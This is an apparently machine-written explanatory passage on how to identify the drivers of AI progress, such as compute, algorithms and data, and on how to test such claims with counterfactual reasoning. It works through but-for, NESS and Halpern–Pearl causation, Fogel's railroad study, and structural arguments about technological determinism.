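# How to identify which variables drive AI development, and how to test the answer with counterfactuals

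## The question and the terms needed to ask it

The development of artificial intelligence (AI) depends on computing power, algorithms, data, researchers and funding. People disagree about how much each matters, and governments and companies already act on one answer or another. In October 2022, for example, the United States banned the sale to Chinese organisations of the computer chips most relevant to AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes the aim of such controls as slowing a rival's technological advance, especially in military capability. The controls can do that only if access to chips greatly affects what a country's developers can build.

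A company's own choices raise a similar issue. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the prospectus for its first public sale of shares in October 2026. In it, the company disclosed that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). The delay may have set back the whole field, or a rival may have trained an equivalent model in the meantime, in which case Anthropic lost a few months and the rest of the field was unaffected.

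We can't say how much access to AI chips or one developer's decision matters without specifying what it might matter for and what the alternative was. The *trajectory* of AI is the course of its development over time: what developers build, when, in what order, which of them build it, and what properties the results have. A *driver* is a variable that, if changed, would change the trajectory in some stated respect.

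### The inputs to AI progress

Sastry and colleagues group the technical inputs to AI development as the "AI triad" of data, algorithms and compute. *Compute* is the computing power that developers use to train, test and run AI models, measured in arithmetic operations or hardware capacity. *Algorithms* here means both the design of a model and the method of training it. *Data* is the text, images and other material that a model learns from, some of it now generated by other models.

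All three need skilled people, and sometimes those people's work explains an advance that the other inputs do not. The inventors of the transformer, the design behind today's leading language models, had about as much data and compute as earlier researchers.

"Access to compute" covers several uses of computing power. One is training a model, which means passing enormous quantities of data through it while adjusting its internal numbers, called weights. Another is the many experiments, failed attempts and unreleased models that come before a final training run. A third is running the finished model for users, called inference.

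Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the final run's share of research and development compute spending at 9.6 per cent for OpenAI, and at 12.3 per cent for Z.ai and 22.6 per cent for MiniMax, two smaller Chinese developers. The final run's share of the arithmetic done may differ from its share of spending, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts inference at roughly half of OpenAI's compute in 2025.

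A shortage of chips can therefore hurt a developer in several ways. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* says that a "compute-poor" developer will find it harder to run experiments, train bigger models and serve many users, though it can partly compensate by using its chips more efficiently. Running fewer experiments slows the search for new methods, while a smaller final training run directly limits the next model. A developer with too little capacity for inference loses customers first, and only later does the lost revenue reduce its ability to do research.

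Money buys the other inputs. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). It spent $2.38 billion of that on serving customers and most of the rest on training, research and its own use of Claude. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so a change in a developer's finances may take more than a year to affect how much compute it has, and longer to affect its models.

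### Scaling laws and effective compute

Compute has a special place in these debates because of *scaling laws*. A scaling law is an observed pattern in which general performance, for a given model design, improves predictably as training compute rises. Going from one unit of compute to ten brings roughly the same gain as going from ten to a hundred, so each further gain of that size takes far more compute than the last.

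The regularity holds for broad measures, such as how well a model predicts text, but much less well for particular skills. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of adding large numbers, where performance jumped once users prompted models to work step by step.

*Algorithmic progress* is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 outperforms its predecessor GPT-4.5 on a range of tests, although the *Safety Report* notes that OpenAI probably trained it with less compute. The *compute-equivalent gain* from such an improvement is the factor by which compute would have had to increase to bring the same benefit under the old methods. The word "algorithmic" is a little misleading because, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out, the usual estimates also include improvements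 in data.

Multiplying physical compute by the efficiency of the algorithms gives *effective compute*. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) does the sum for GPT-2 and GPT-4, two OpenAI language models about four years apart. Physical training compute rose about 10,000-fold between them, and the calculation assumes that algorithms became three times as efficient each year:

10,000 × 3⁴ = 10,000 × 81 = 810,000

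By these figures, GPT-4 had about 800,000 times the effective training compute of GPT-2. Including the improvements that developers make after the main training run would bring the factor closer to ten million.

Multiplying compute by algorithmic efficiency assumes that an algorithmic improvement gives the same proportional gain at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that some of the most important improvements help developers with a lot of compute far more than those with little. If so, the algorithmic factor partly reflects growth in compute, and we cannot use a figure for effective compute to determine what algorithms would have achieved without the additional chips.

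### What a variable can drive

People who claim that something "drives AI progress" usually don't specify which aspect of the trajectory they mean. They could mean the date when a capability first appears, the level the best models reach by a given year, or the order in which discoveries are made. They could also mean which company and country lead, how good the safeguards are on a model of a given strength, or whether that model's weights are secret or free for anyone to download.

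The same variable can be decisive for one aspect of AI development and nearly irrelevant to another. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) ties leadership at the frontier mainly to compute, while efficiency matters more for how cheaply others can reach existing capabilities. Two people who agree on every fact may therefore disagree about which of the two "matters more" because they have different outcomes in mind.

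Distillation is an even clearer example of a variable that affects how a capability spreads but not when it first appears. A developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Because it needs a teacher, distillation cannot by itself push the best models further, as the *Safety Report* observes, but it can greatly shorten the time followers need to catch up.

Developers' decisions vary in the same way. A company that releases its model's weights cannot recall them, so that model stays open permanently, even if several rivals have equally strong models that they keep secret. A company that postpones a training run may lose the lead to a competitor without much changing when someone first has the capability. A chip shortage could conceivably speed up the discovery of more efficient training methods and delay very large models, which would change the order of events but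 perhaps not the level of capability reached ten years later.

A usable question therefore names the aspect, the size of the change and the alternative. For example, "Do chips matter?" could become "If this developer had half its current number of chips from next January, how many months later would it reach a specified score on a specified test?" The new question is still hard to answer, but people who disagree about the answer will at least be addressing the same question.

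### The but-for test and structural explanation

The *but-for test* counts something as a cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. The result depends heavily on how the outcome is described. For example, Anthropic's delay of its training run may well pass the test if the outcome is "Anthropic's model arrived late". If the outcome is "no developer had a model of that strength by the end of the year", the delay passes only if nobody else would have built one, and judging that requires knowing about the other developers. The test gives the wrong answer when a backup cause stood ready or when several causes were each enough to bring about the outcome.

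A *structural explanation* attributes an outcome to constraints and incentives that would have produced it even with many different people and events. Suppose that chips had become cheap enough, and the potential profit large enough, for any of ten companies to train a large language model within two years. The history of the first company to do so would then explain little about why such models exist. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) uses a related idea in its category of "structural risks" from AI, which are harms that arise among many people, organisations or systems, and that changing one person's behaviour or one system's safety controls would not have prevented. Structural explanations don't imply technological determinism, the doctrine that technology follows a fixed course whatever people choose, because people can sometimes change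 the constraints and incentives.

The two approaches can be compatible. An engineer's decision may be a but-for cause of the month in which a model appeared, while market conditions explain why any such model appeared that decade.

### Interventions and causal diagrams

Both approaches rest on *counterfactuals*, statements about what would have happened had something been otherwise. To reason about these without muddle, statisticians and philosophers draw causal diagrams, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. A small one for AI has three variables:

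money → compute → capability

Suppose, for illustration, that each unit of money buys one unit of compute, and that capability is zero at one unit of compute and rises by one point with each tenfold increase. A developer who spends 100 units of money then has 100 units of compute and a capability of 2.

Now a government limits this developer to 10 units of compute. The limit is an *intervention* because it sets a variable to a value from outside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) describes this operation as "breaking the arrows" that point into the variable while leaving the rest of the system as it was. Here the limit removes the arrow from money to compute but leaves the arrow from compute to capability. Capability therefore falls to 1, while the developer still has its 100 units of money.

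Observing a low value is a different matter. An outsider who simply notices that some developer has 10 units of compute, and knows of no limit, should infer that it has only 10 units of money. In the three-variable diagram this makes no difference to the predicted capability, which is 1 in either case. But money also pays for researchers, and that gives it another route to capability:

money → researchers → capability

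With this route added, a poor developer has fewer chips and a weaker research staff. Comparing rich developers with poor ones will then exaggerate the effect of chips, since part of the gap comes from the staff. Only the intervention isolates that effect. *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) defines its subject as the science of understanding the consequences of interventions.

An arrow shows that one variable depends on another, but not how strongly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) assigns each arrow an *elasticity*, the percentage change in an output that follows a one per cent change in an input while the other inputs stay fixed. If the elasticity of capability with respect to compute were 0.5, one per cent more compute would raise capability by half a per cent. The paper's diagrams also contain loops, because more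 capable models earn more revenue, which pays for more compute. One can often unroll such a loop by giving each variable a date, so that capability this year raises revenue next year, which adds to compute the year after.

### Explaining the past and judging the future

Someone explaining a past development knows how it turned out and can look up what the rivals were doing. Someone judging a proposed chip restriction knows neither and has to rely on things like conditional forecasts, which estimate an outcome assuming some other event happens. Acting on whatever best explains the past can fail in several ways.

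A variable may predict an outcome well even if changing it would not change the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses the example of a barometer, whose reading predicts storms because atmospheric pressure affects both. Moving the needle by hand does not change the weather. Similarly, the number of chips a developer has on order might forecast its next model very well simply because rich and ambitious developers order the most.

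Some causes are also beyond anyone's control, such as the friction between continental plates that causes earthquakes. The inputs to AI differ less starkly in how controllable they are, but the difference matters a good deal for policy. Governments can withhold chips, which are physical goods from a concentrated supply chain, whereas algorithms are easy to share and hard to take back, as Sastry and colleagues emphasise. Even if compute and algorithms had contributed equally to past progress, compute would give governments a much better way to influence AI development.

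The relationship may have changed. For years the main gains came from larger training runs, but by early 2026 the *Safety Report* found that gains came increasingly from work done after the main training run and from extra compute when models are used. Even an account that explained the earlier period perfectly could mislead a regulator who watches only the size of training runs.

People also respond to being acted upon. Sastry and colleagues mention reports that China stockpiled chip-making equipment and materials in anticipation of controls, and commentators' concern that the controls would speed up its efforts to make its own chips. A study of years without such controls could not have recorded either response.

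## Applying the but-for test to a past development

Even when we know how a past development turned out, we have to argue for what would have happened otherwise, and that argument is easier to check if it follows the same steps each time. Suppose a developer, Lab A, was the first to build a model that passed a certain programming exam, and we want to know how much its project mattered.

1. Name the outcome and its date. Here the outcome is that some developer has a model that passes the exam, which first happened in June 2024. "Lab A has such a model" would be a different outcome, and a much easier one to prevent.
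2. Name the contrast. "Without Lab A's project" could mean that the company never existed, that it began a year later, that it had half as many chips, or that it spent the money on something else. Let us say that its managers cancelled the project in January 2023 and dismissed the team.
3. Say what stays the same. Everything before January 2023 does, and so does anything later that the cancellation couldn't have affected, such as how many chips the factories turned out that year.
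4. Let the substitutes respond. In reality Lab B's model passed the exam in November 2024, five months after Lab A's. But Lab B had copied a method that Lab A published, and would have needed three more months to find it alone. It could also have hired some of Lab A's researchers, which would have saved it a month.
5. State the result as a delay or a difference. Lab B would have got there in January 2025, so cancelling Lab A's project would have delayed the first such model by 5 + 3 − 1 = 7 months.

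The follower was only five months behind the leader, but the leader's presence affected the follower's date, so this gap is not a reliable measure of the delay that removing the leader would have caused. It understates the delay if the follower copied from the leader, and overstates it if the leader had taken staff or chips that the follower wanted.

A delay is also more informative than a yes or no, because the yes or no depends on the deadline. Lab A's project was a but-for cause of "some model passes by the end of 2024" but not of "some model passes by the end of 2025". A delay can also be given as a range to show uncertainty. If Lab B might have needed one to six months to find the method, the delay was between five and ten months.

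### Choosing the alternative history

In 1973, the philosopher David Lewis offered a justification for changing the managers' decision while leaving alone whatever led to it, which may otherwise look arbitrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* calls his theory the best known and most thoroughly elaborated of its kind. Lewis would consider the possible worlds most similar to ours in which the managers cancelled the project. If the model arrives late in those worlds, it would have arrived late if they had cancelled the project in ours.

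The answer depends heavily on what counts as similar. Lewis treated a small, local violation of the laws of nature, which he called a miracle, as a smaller departure from our world than a widespread change to its past. The nearest world without Lab A's project is therefore exactly like ours until shortly before the decision, when a small miracle leads the managers to choose differently. We shouldn't infer that Lab A must have been short of money to cancel the project, and then remove its money too, because that would remove much more than the project.

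The legal scholars Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, find Lewis's ranking of miracles arbitrary and think that counterfactual questions often end in speculation. Their example is a driver who was ten miles an hour over the speed limit. Without the speeding, he might have driven at the limit, or more slowly, or spent the day playing golf. In practice, lawyers change only the condition at issue and work out the rest from what they know about how such things usually go. Wright and Puppe conclude that Lewis's method also depends mainly on this general knowledge of causes. That seems right for AI, where an analyst's view of how long a competent lab needs to reproduce a rival's result will affect the answer far more than any theory of possible worlds.

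The computer scientist Judea Pearl's approach puts this general knowledge into equations. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, explains it with a forest fire. Lightning either strikes (1) or doesn't (0), an arsonist either drops a match (1) or doesn't (0), and the forest either burns (1) or doesn't (0). If either event is enough to start a fire, the equation is

fire = the larger of (lightning, match)

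If the wood is so wet that a fire needs both, it is

fire = the smaller of (lightning, match)

To find out what would have happened without the match, we intervene by setting it to 0 and solving the other equations unchanged. With lightning at 1, only the first equation still gives a fire. Halpern points out that the solution of the altered equations can serve as Lewis's closest world, so an analyst needn't choose between the two approaches.

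Writing the equations requires people to state their assumptions. Two historians who disagree about whether the match mattered may discover that they actually disagree about how wet the wood was. Halpern acknowledges that the method cannot determine who is right. It also cannot identify a cause that the modeller left out. For example, a model of lung cancer without a variable for smoking cannot identify smoking as a cause.

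In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward says that a proper intervention on a variable must override the variable's usual causes, affect the outcome only through that variable, and be unrelated to the outcome's other causes. Suppose a government closed Lab A, and the closure frightened Lab B into stopping too. The total delay would fairly measure the closure's effect, but it would overstate how much Lab A's project mattered, because part of the delay came from scaring Lab B.

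Political scientists usually have to judge alternative histories without equations. Tetlock and Belkin (1996), in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics*, proposed six criteria for judging them. The supposed cause and effect should be clear. The assumptions that link them should be consistent with each other and with the supposed cause. The alternative history should change as little well-established history as possible, fit well-established theory, and fit well-established statistical regularities. It should also imply something we can check elsewhere.

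A counterfactual should change as little of history as possible. If Lab A's managers approved the project by four votes to three, imagining that one supporter voted against it is a small change. Imagining that nobody made powerful AI chips before 2025, with all else the same, is much less plausible, because the people who wanted such chips and the companies able to make them would still have been there. It is equally important that the counterfactual fit known regularities. If rivals had typically matched a leading lab's results within a year, anyone who claims that cancelling Lab A's project would have delayed the field by ten years needs a special reason. Other labs provide a further check, since anyone who attributes Lab A's lead to its chip supply should expect other well-supplied labs to have done well too.

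These criteria rule out many bad stories, but several stories can still meet all six. For example, Lab B might plausibly have found the method in one month or in six, in which case the honest answer is a range.

### Fogel and the American railroads

The economic historian Robert Fogel did the best-known study of this kind. Most of his predecessors thought the railroad had been indispensable to American growth in the nineteenth century, and the evidence looked overwhelming. Boats carried six times as much freight as railroads in 1851–52, but by 1889 railroads carried five times as much as boats. Towns grew along the railroad lines, and many canals closed.

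Fogel (1962), in *A Quantitative Approach to the Study of Railroads in American Economic Growth*, replied that all this showed only an association. When two services are close substitutes, a small difference in price can move nearly all customers to the cheaper one. The railroads' success therefore proved that they were cheaper, but not by how much, and their benefit to the country depended on the size of that difference. Likewise, if almost every AI developer uses one company's chips or one model design, we can infer that it was better than the next best option, but perhaps only slightly.

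Fogel then narrowed the question to something he could measure, which was whether long-distance trade in farm products had depended on long-haul railroads. By 1890 the north-eastern states grew only 36 per cent of the wheat they consumed. Food came to them from Chicago and other large Midwestern markets, which supplied some ninety cities in the East and South. Fogel took the shipments of 1890 as they were and compared what they cost with what it would have cost to send the same goods between the same cities without railroads. He called the difference the *social saving*. Leunig (2010), in *Social savings*, gives the general formula:

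social saving = (unit cost before the innovation − unit cost after it) × quantity after it

If a million people buy something for $8 that would otherwise have cost them $10, the social saving is $2 million.

Fogel replaced the railroads with rivers, canals and wagons. Wagons were so expensive that farmers would have used them only for short trips to the water. National Review reports his estimate that farming would have been unprofitable more than about forty miles from a navigable waterway. He also worked out which canals people would have built if there had been no trains, rather than just removing the railroads from the map of 1890. This is the step in which substitutes respond, and it can greatly change the result, because investors who could not put their money into railroads would have had decades to put it into something else.

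The saving was small. In the book that followed, *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964), Fogel put it at about 0.6 per cent of national output in 1890 for long-distance farm shipments and under 5 per cent for all freight. In an economy growing by 4 per cent a year, losing 5 per cent of output amounts to a delay of a little over a year.

Fogel argued that his method, if anything, exaggerated the saving, because it kept shipments the same, whereas people without railroads would have grown more food near the cities or moved closer to the farms. Leunig calculates how much this matters when a one per cent rise in price reduces the quantity people buy by about one per cent. If the innovation halves the price, the real gain to buyers is 69 per cent of the social saving, and if the price falls to a tenth, it is only 26 per cent. The price of compute has fallen by far more than that. Nobody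 would have bought today's quantity of compute at the prices of twenty years ago, so multiplying the two gives far too large a benefit.

The economist Paul David (1969), in *Transport innovation and economic growth*, attacked the claim that Fogel's figure was an upper limit. He objected that Fogel assumed waterways could absorb an immense amount of extra traffic without becoming more expensive to use, although canals get crowded and can run short of water. He also argued that cheap transport may bring gains that freight charges don't reflect. A factory with access to a national market can grow to an efficient size and learn from producing more. If that happened on a large scale, the social saving leaves out much of the railroads' economic benefit.

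These objections have held up rather well. Albert Fishlow, who studied the same problem, thought that the saving on all products in 1890 was at least 15 per cent of output. Economists who later allowed for factories that had been too small to be efficient also found much larger gains than Fogel did. Fogel's argument that market share does not show whether a technology was indispensable still holds, but his estimate is less secure because it depends on how the rest of the economy would have developed over sixty years, and the records of 1890 contain little about that.

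A lab's decision is easier to judge in this respect because the alternative history covers months instead of decades. But an analyst who says that Lab B would have filled the gap is assuming that Lab B could have found the extra chips, staff and customers without paying much more for them, which is close to the hidden assumption that David attacked.

### When no lab passes the test

Suppose that Labs A, B and C, working separately and with their own chips, all reach the same result in the same week. The outcome to explain is that some lab has the result by the end of the month. Without Lab A, the outcome still happens because B and C reach the result. The same is true if we remove B or C instead. No single lab's work passes the but-for test, even though the outcome came from the labs' work.

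This is overdetermination, in which several causes were each enough to produce the result, so removing any one of them changes nothing. In *pre-emption*, only one cause produced the result, but a backup would have produced it if that cause had been absent. Suppose Lab A publishes the result in June, and Lab B, three weeks from finishing, gives up. Lab A's work again fails the but-for test for "some lab has the result by the end of the year", because Lab B would otherwise have carried on and finished.

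Wright and Puppe illustrate the difference with two fires, each big enough to destroy a house. If the fires merge and then burn the house down, both are causes. If one fire burns it down before the other arrives, only the first is a cause. To tell which case an AI development resembles, we need to know how far each lab had got and when, so dated experiment logs and drafts are better evidence than the founders' memories.

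Some defenders of the but-for test try to answer objections to it by describing the outcome in more detail. For example, "Lab A's version of the result, published on 3 June" would certainly not have existed without Lab A. Wright and Puppe object that this method can turn anything into a cause. If the description of an injury includes the fact that the victim was wearing a hat, the hat becomes necessary for the injury as described. The outcome should include the date if we care about the date, as we often do in AI, and the analyst should decide that before looking at who did what.

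Another proposal is to test the three labs as a group. If all three had been absent, there would have been no result, so the group passes. But a group made up of the three labs and an unrelated company would also pass, because the test doesn't exclude irrelevant members. The group test is still the right one for judging an agreement that would have bound all three labs.

### The NESS test

In 1748, Hume defined a cause as something that is always followed by its effect, and then as something without which the effect would never have existed, as though the two definitions were equivalent. The but-for test comes from the second definition. The usual way to repair the test is to return to the first and ask what was sufficient for the effect.

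Wright (1985), in *Causation in Tort Law*, building on work by the legal philosophers Herbert Hart and Tony Honoré, called it the *NESS test*, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". A condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that actually existed and were together enough for the outcome, and the set would not have been enough without it. For Lab A, the set might contain its team, its chips, its data and the research others had published by then. These were enough to produce the result, and without the team they would not have been. The set doesn't need to include anything from Labs B and C. Each of them has its own set, so the work of all three labs counts as a cause. The bakery is not a cause, because it belongs to no such set.

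The test also handles contributions that are neither necessary nor sufficient alone. If a committee needs two votes to approve a project and all three members vote for it, no single vote is necessary or sufficient. But each vote is a necessary part of a pair that is sufficient.

Halpern objects that the test depends on the word "sufficient", which nobody has properly defined. He discusses Wright's example in which Claire poisons Pamela's tea, Pamela drinks it, and David shoots her dead before the poison works. The poisoning and the drinking look sufficient for her death, which would make Claire's act a cause of it. Wright and Puppe answer that a set of conditions counts as sufficient only if the whole process leading from it to the outcome was completed, and the poison's was not. This gives the right verdict, but someone applying the test must already know which process was completed. That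 information often exists for a published AI result, but it may not exist for something as diffuse as a fall in training costs across an industry.

Even Wright and Puppe disagree about some cases. Suppose a shared computing project needs 20,000 chips, and one partner brings 20,000 and another 10,000. Wright would count the smaller contribution as a cause, because it completes a sufficient set that includes "at least 10,000" of the larger partner's chips. Puppe would not, because the larger partner brought enough by itself.

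The NESS test establishes whether something contributed at all, which a court needs to know before it considers liability, but it does not rank the contributors.

### The Halpern–Pearl definition

Halpern and Pearl kept the counterfactual but allowed the analyst to change some other things before applying it. Their definition of an *actual cause*, meaning a cause of one particular event, has three conditions. In slightly simplified form, they are:

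- The supposed cause and the outcome both happened.
- There is some setting of the other variables under which removing the cause removes the outcome. With the cause in place, the outcome must still occur under that setting, even if we return any of the variables on the path from cause to outcome to the values they really had.
- The cause contains nothing superfluous.

The definition is easy to apply to three labs. If we set Labs B and C to "no result", the outcome depends on Lab A, so Lab A's work is a cause. By the same reasoning, Lab B's work and Lab C's work are also causes.

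Pre-emption shows why the second condition is so elaborate. Consider again the case in which Lab A published and Lab B gave up:

A publishes = A works on it  
B publishes = B works on it, and A does not publish  
the result exists = A publishes, or B publishes

Both labs worked on the result, but only Lab A published it. To test whether Lab A's work was a cause, we keep "B publishes" at its real value, "no". Removing Lab A's work then removes the result, so Lab A's work was a cause. To test Lab B's work, we suppose that Lab A did no work. The result then depends on Lab B's work, but the test also requires the result to remain when we return "B publishes" to "no". It does not, because neither lab would then have published, so Lab B's work was not a cause.

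This verdict depends on the model's level of detail. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) illustrates this with two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first. In a model that records only who threw and whether the bottle broke, both throws count as causes. Billy's throw is ruled out only when the model also records whose rock hit the bottle. Similarly, a history of AI that lists which labs were working on a problem, but not which finished, will wrongly include the unfinished work among the causes.

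Halpern's *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) introduced a stricter version of the definition, in which the analyst may hold other variables fixed only at their actual values. Under this version, the three labs' projects together are the cause of the result, and each project is only part of the cause. In *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021), Beckers calls the Halpern–Pearl definitions by far the most influential accounts of causation, mentions dozens of papers that try to improve on them, and compares twelve formal definitions of his own. The main versions agree about most ordinary cases of pre-emption, where the definition is most useful because it identifies which of several candidates actually produced an event that a backup would otherwise have produced.

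### Degrees of responsibility

Both repairs give a yes or a no. Chockler and Halpern wanted a number, because a vote in an 11–0 election seems to matter less than a vote in a 6–5 election. They define the *degree of responsibility* of a cause as

1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other things that we would have to change before the outcome depended on this cause alone. Anything that isn't a cause gets 0.

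In the 6–5 election, each of the six winning votes was already decisive, so k is 0 and each vote's degree of responsibility is 1. In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so k is 5 and the degree is 1/6. With our three labs, the other two would both have to fail before the result depended on Lab A, so k is 2 and each lab's degree is 1/3.

The figure of 1/3 for the labs shows how much redundancy there was. Chockler and Halpern suggest this reading when they use the measure to check computer systems. If three parts of a system each have a degree of 1/3 for some result, the system can lose any two of them and still deliver it. The figure isn't a share of the credit, because degrees don't generally add up to one. The eleven voters' degrees add up to 11/6, and those of the six winners in the close election add up to 6.

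*Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) reports that the measure broadly agrees with how people allocate responsibility. Halpern nevertheless calls it naive and mentions an alternative, 1/2ᵏ, which would give each lab 1/4. He also describes an election in which one person controls 1,000 votes and can split them, while another controls a single vote. If both support the winner, the person with one vote gets a degree of responsibility of 1/2, because changing how the other person splits the 1,000 votes counts as only one change. In the same way, the measure could make a small lab look as important as a giant one.

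The measure also doesn't count the different ways a cause can become decisive. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) gives an example in which three players each score 1/2, even though one belongs to both responsible pairs and the others to only one each. The paper's alternative uses the Shapley value, which averages a player's contribution over every order in which the players could join.

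Pre-emption is a problem here too. Lab A's degree is 1 if we may suppose that Lab B would still have failed to publish with nobody ahead of it. If we rule that out as unrealistic, the result depends on Lab A only if we also remove Lab B's work, and Lab A's degree falls to 1/2.

All of these degrees assume that we know the facts. For someone who had to act without knowing them, Chockler and Halpern define a *degree of blame*, which is the degree of responsibility the person should have expected beforehand. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and only one rifle has a live bullet, but nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. A lab that didn't know whether it had competitors was in a similar position.

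### Responsibility and the effect of a decision

These numbers don't measure what would have changed if a lab had stopped. Each of the three labs has a degree of responsibility of 1/3, but cancelling any one project would not have delayed the result. In the pre-emption case, Lab A's degree of responsibility is 1 or 1/2, and cancelling its project would have delayed the result by three weeks, or slightly more if Lab B had been relying on Lab A's earlier papers. Lab A's degree of responsibility would have been the same if Lab B had been ten years behind instead of three weeks.

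Someone can cause an outcome and also delay it. Wright and Puppe mention a traveller in the desert whose enemy poisons his water. Another enemy, who doesn't know about the poison, empties the canteen, and the traveller dies of thirst. The second enemy caused the death but may have prolonged the traveller's life. Similarly, a company might hire away a rival's best team just before it succeeds, manage the team badly, and produce the result a year later than the rival would have.

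The law keeps these questions apart. Wright's *Causation (Contribution) and the "No Worse Off" Limitation on Liability* separates whether someone's conduct contributed to an injury from whether the victim would have suffered the same injury anyway. If so, that may limit what the defendant owes, but the conduct still contributed. A historian assigning credit for an AI system needs to know who contributed, while a manager deciding whether to go ahead has to estimate how much difference the decision will make before knowing what rivals will do.

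That difference also depends on who is deciding. None of the three labs would have changed anything by stopping alone, but a regulator with authority over all three could have prevented the result that month.

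## Testing a structural explanation

A structural explanation of why three labs reached the same result in the same week might be that chips had become cheap, the methods were public and there was money to be made.

### What a structural explanation claims

In *Forms of Explanation* (1981), the philosopher Alan Garfinkel discusses a rabbit that a fox has eaten. If the area was full of foxes, another one would probably have caught the rabbit on a different route, so the number of foxes explains why it died at all. Its passing too close to that fox explains only when and where it died. Giving this as the reason for its death is misleading because it suggests that the rabbit would have lived if it had gone another way.

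In *Program Explanation*, Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit (1990) asked how a general condition can explain an event that particular things alone cause. One of their examples is a sealed flask that cracks when the water in it boils. A particular molecule breaks the first bond in the glass, but the water's temperature makes it almost certain that some molecule will hit the glass hard enough. The temperature does this without being an extra force alongside the molecules. Jackson and Pettit compare it to a computer program, which ensures that certain things happen although the electronics cause them. Similarly, cheap chips may make it nearly certain that someone will train a model, although the chips don't train it themselves.

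People in a structural explanation still make choices. In *What is a (Social) Structural Explanation?*, Sally Haslanger (2016) describes a couple, Lisa and Larry, who are equally talented but live where women earn less than men and childcare is hard to find. When they have a child, Lisa leaves her job. Her reasons may be good, but they don't explain why so many other women do the same. To explain that, we need to know what options couples in this position have.

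Like the but-for test, these explanations make counterfactual claims, but about many possible changes instead of one. A structural explanation implies that we could change the people and events in many ways and still get the outcome nearly every time. It also implies that changing the structure would make the outcome much less likely, since otherwise the structure wouldn't explain the outcome.

Suppose that ten companies can afford to train a certain kind of model, and that each has a 20 per cent chance of doing so within two years, independently of the others. The chance that at least one succeeds is

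1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89 per cent

If we remove any one company, the chance that another succeeds is still 1 − 0.8⁹, or 87 per cent. But if chips became so expensive that each company's chance fell to 2 per cent, the chance that anyone succeeds would be only 18 per cent. The price of chips therefore explains the model's existence much better than any one company's plans do.

As with the but-for test, the analyst has to say which changes count. An outcome that would still occur if every company had a new chief executive might not occur if a war closed the main chip factories.

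### The case for structure in AI

The best-known structural argument about AI comes from the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate the whole economy. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) argues that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, whatever people choose. It compares humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, where barriers only delay the water.

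They begin with the fact that inventions depend on earlier inventions. Nobody could have made a telescope before people knew how to grind lenses. They argue that an invention soon follows once its prerequisites exist. They infer from the revenue of the chip designer Nvidia that the world did not have enough compute to train a model like GPT-4 until about 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

Barnett and colleagues accept that governments can hold back some technologies. Countries could restrict nuclear power because coal and gas did nearly the same job at nearly the same price. Nuclear weapons had no such substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to stop their spread. Britain failed to keep its industrial machinery from spreading abroad in the early nineteenth century, and American restrictions on strong encryption collapsed within five years in the 1990s. Human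 cloning is only an apparent exception, because it would take decades to give a country any advantage. AI that can do a person's whole job would give a large advantage quickly, so they conclude that someone will build it.

The two-year gap before GPT-4 is weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from a history that included OpenAI, which had already bet heavily on training ever larger models. We want to know how long the compute would have gone unused without such a company, and we can't infer that from the gap.

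In *On Technological Determinism*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe (2015) proposes a mechanism, *military–economic adaptationism*, that could support the general argument. Societies try out different technologies and ways of organising around them, for many reasons. Those that choose badly lose wars or fall behind economically unless they copy their rivals. Eventually, the technologies that remain are mostly those that help a society compete, whether or not anyone wanted that result.

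In Japan, for example, rulers' choices mattered for as long as competition was weak. The rulers restricted foreign contact for more than two centuries, and the country's military technology fell far behind Europe's. American warships arrived in 1853, and within about twenty years Japan had a railway and a conscript army.

Dafoe thinks the scale of the question matters too. Historians who study one invention closely find that people could have chosen differently, while those who compare continents over centuries find that competition overrode such choices, and both can be right.

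Competition also selects only for features that affect who wins. A developer whose models can't write software will lose customers, so we should expect developers to converge on models that can. We have much less reason to expect them to converge on how their models treat a distressed user, or on whether they publish safety tests, unless customers or governments reward these things.

### Replies to Mechanize

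In *Technocalvinism*, Drago replies that civilisations often have what they need for a technology and don't use it. The Aztecs put wheels on toys but didn't use them for transport. The Inca loaded goods on llamas' backs rather than having them pull carts. The ancient Greeks built a geared machine for tracking the heavens, and nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century. These cases are evidence against the claim that an invention follows quickly once its prerequisites exist, but weaker evidence against Dafoe's mechanism, which allows inferior methods to survive where rivals are weak or far away.

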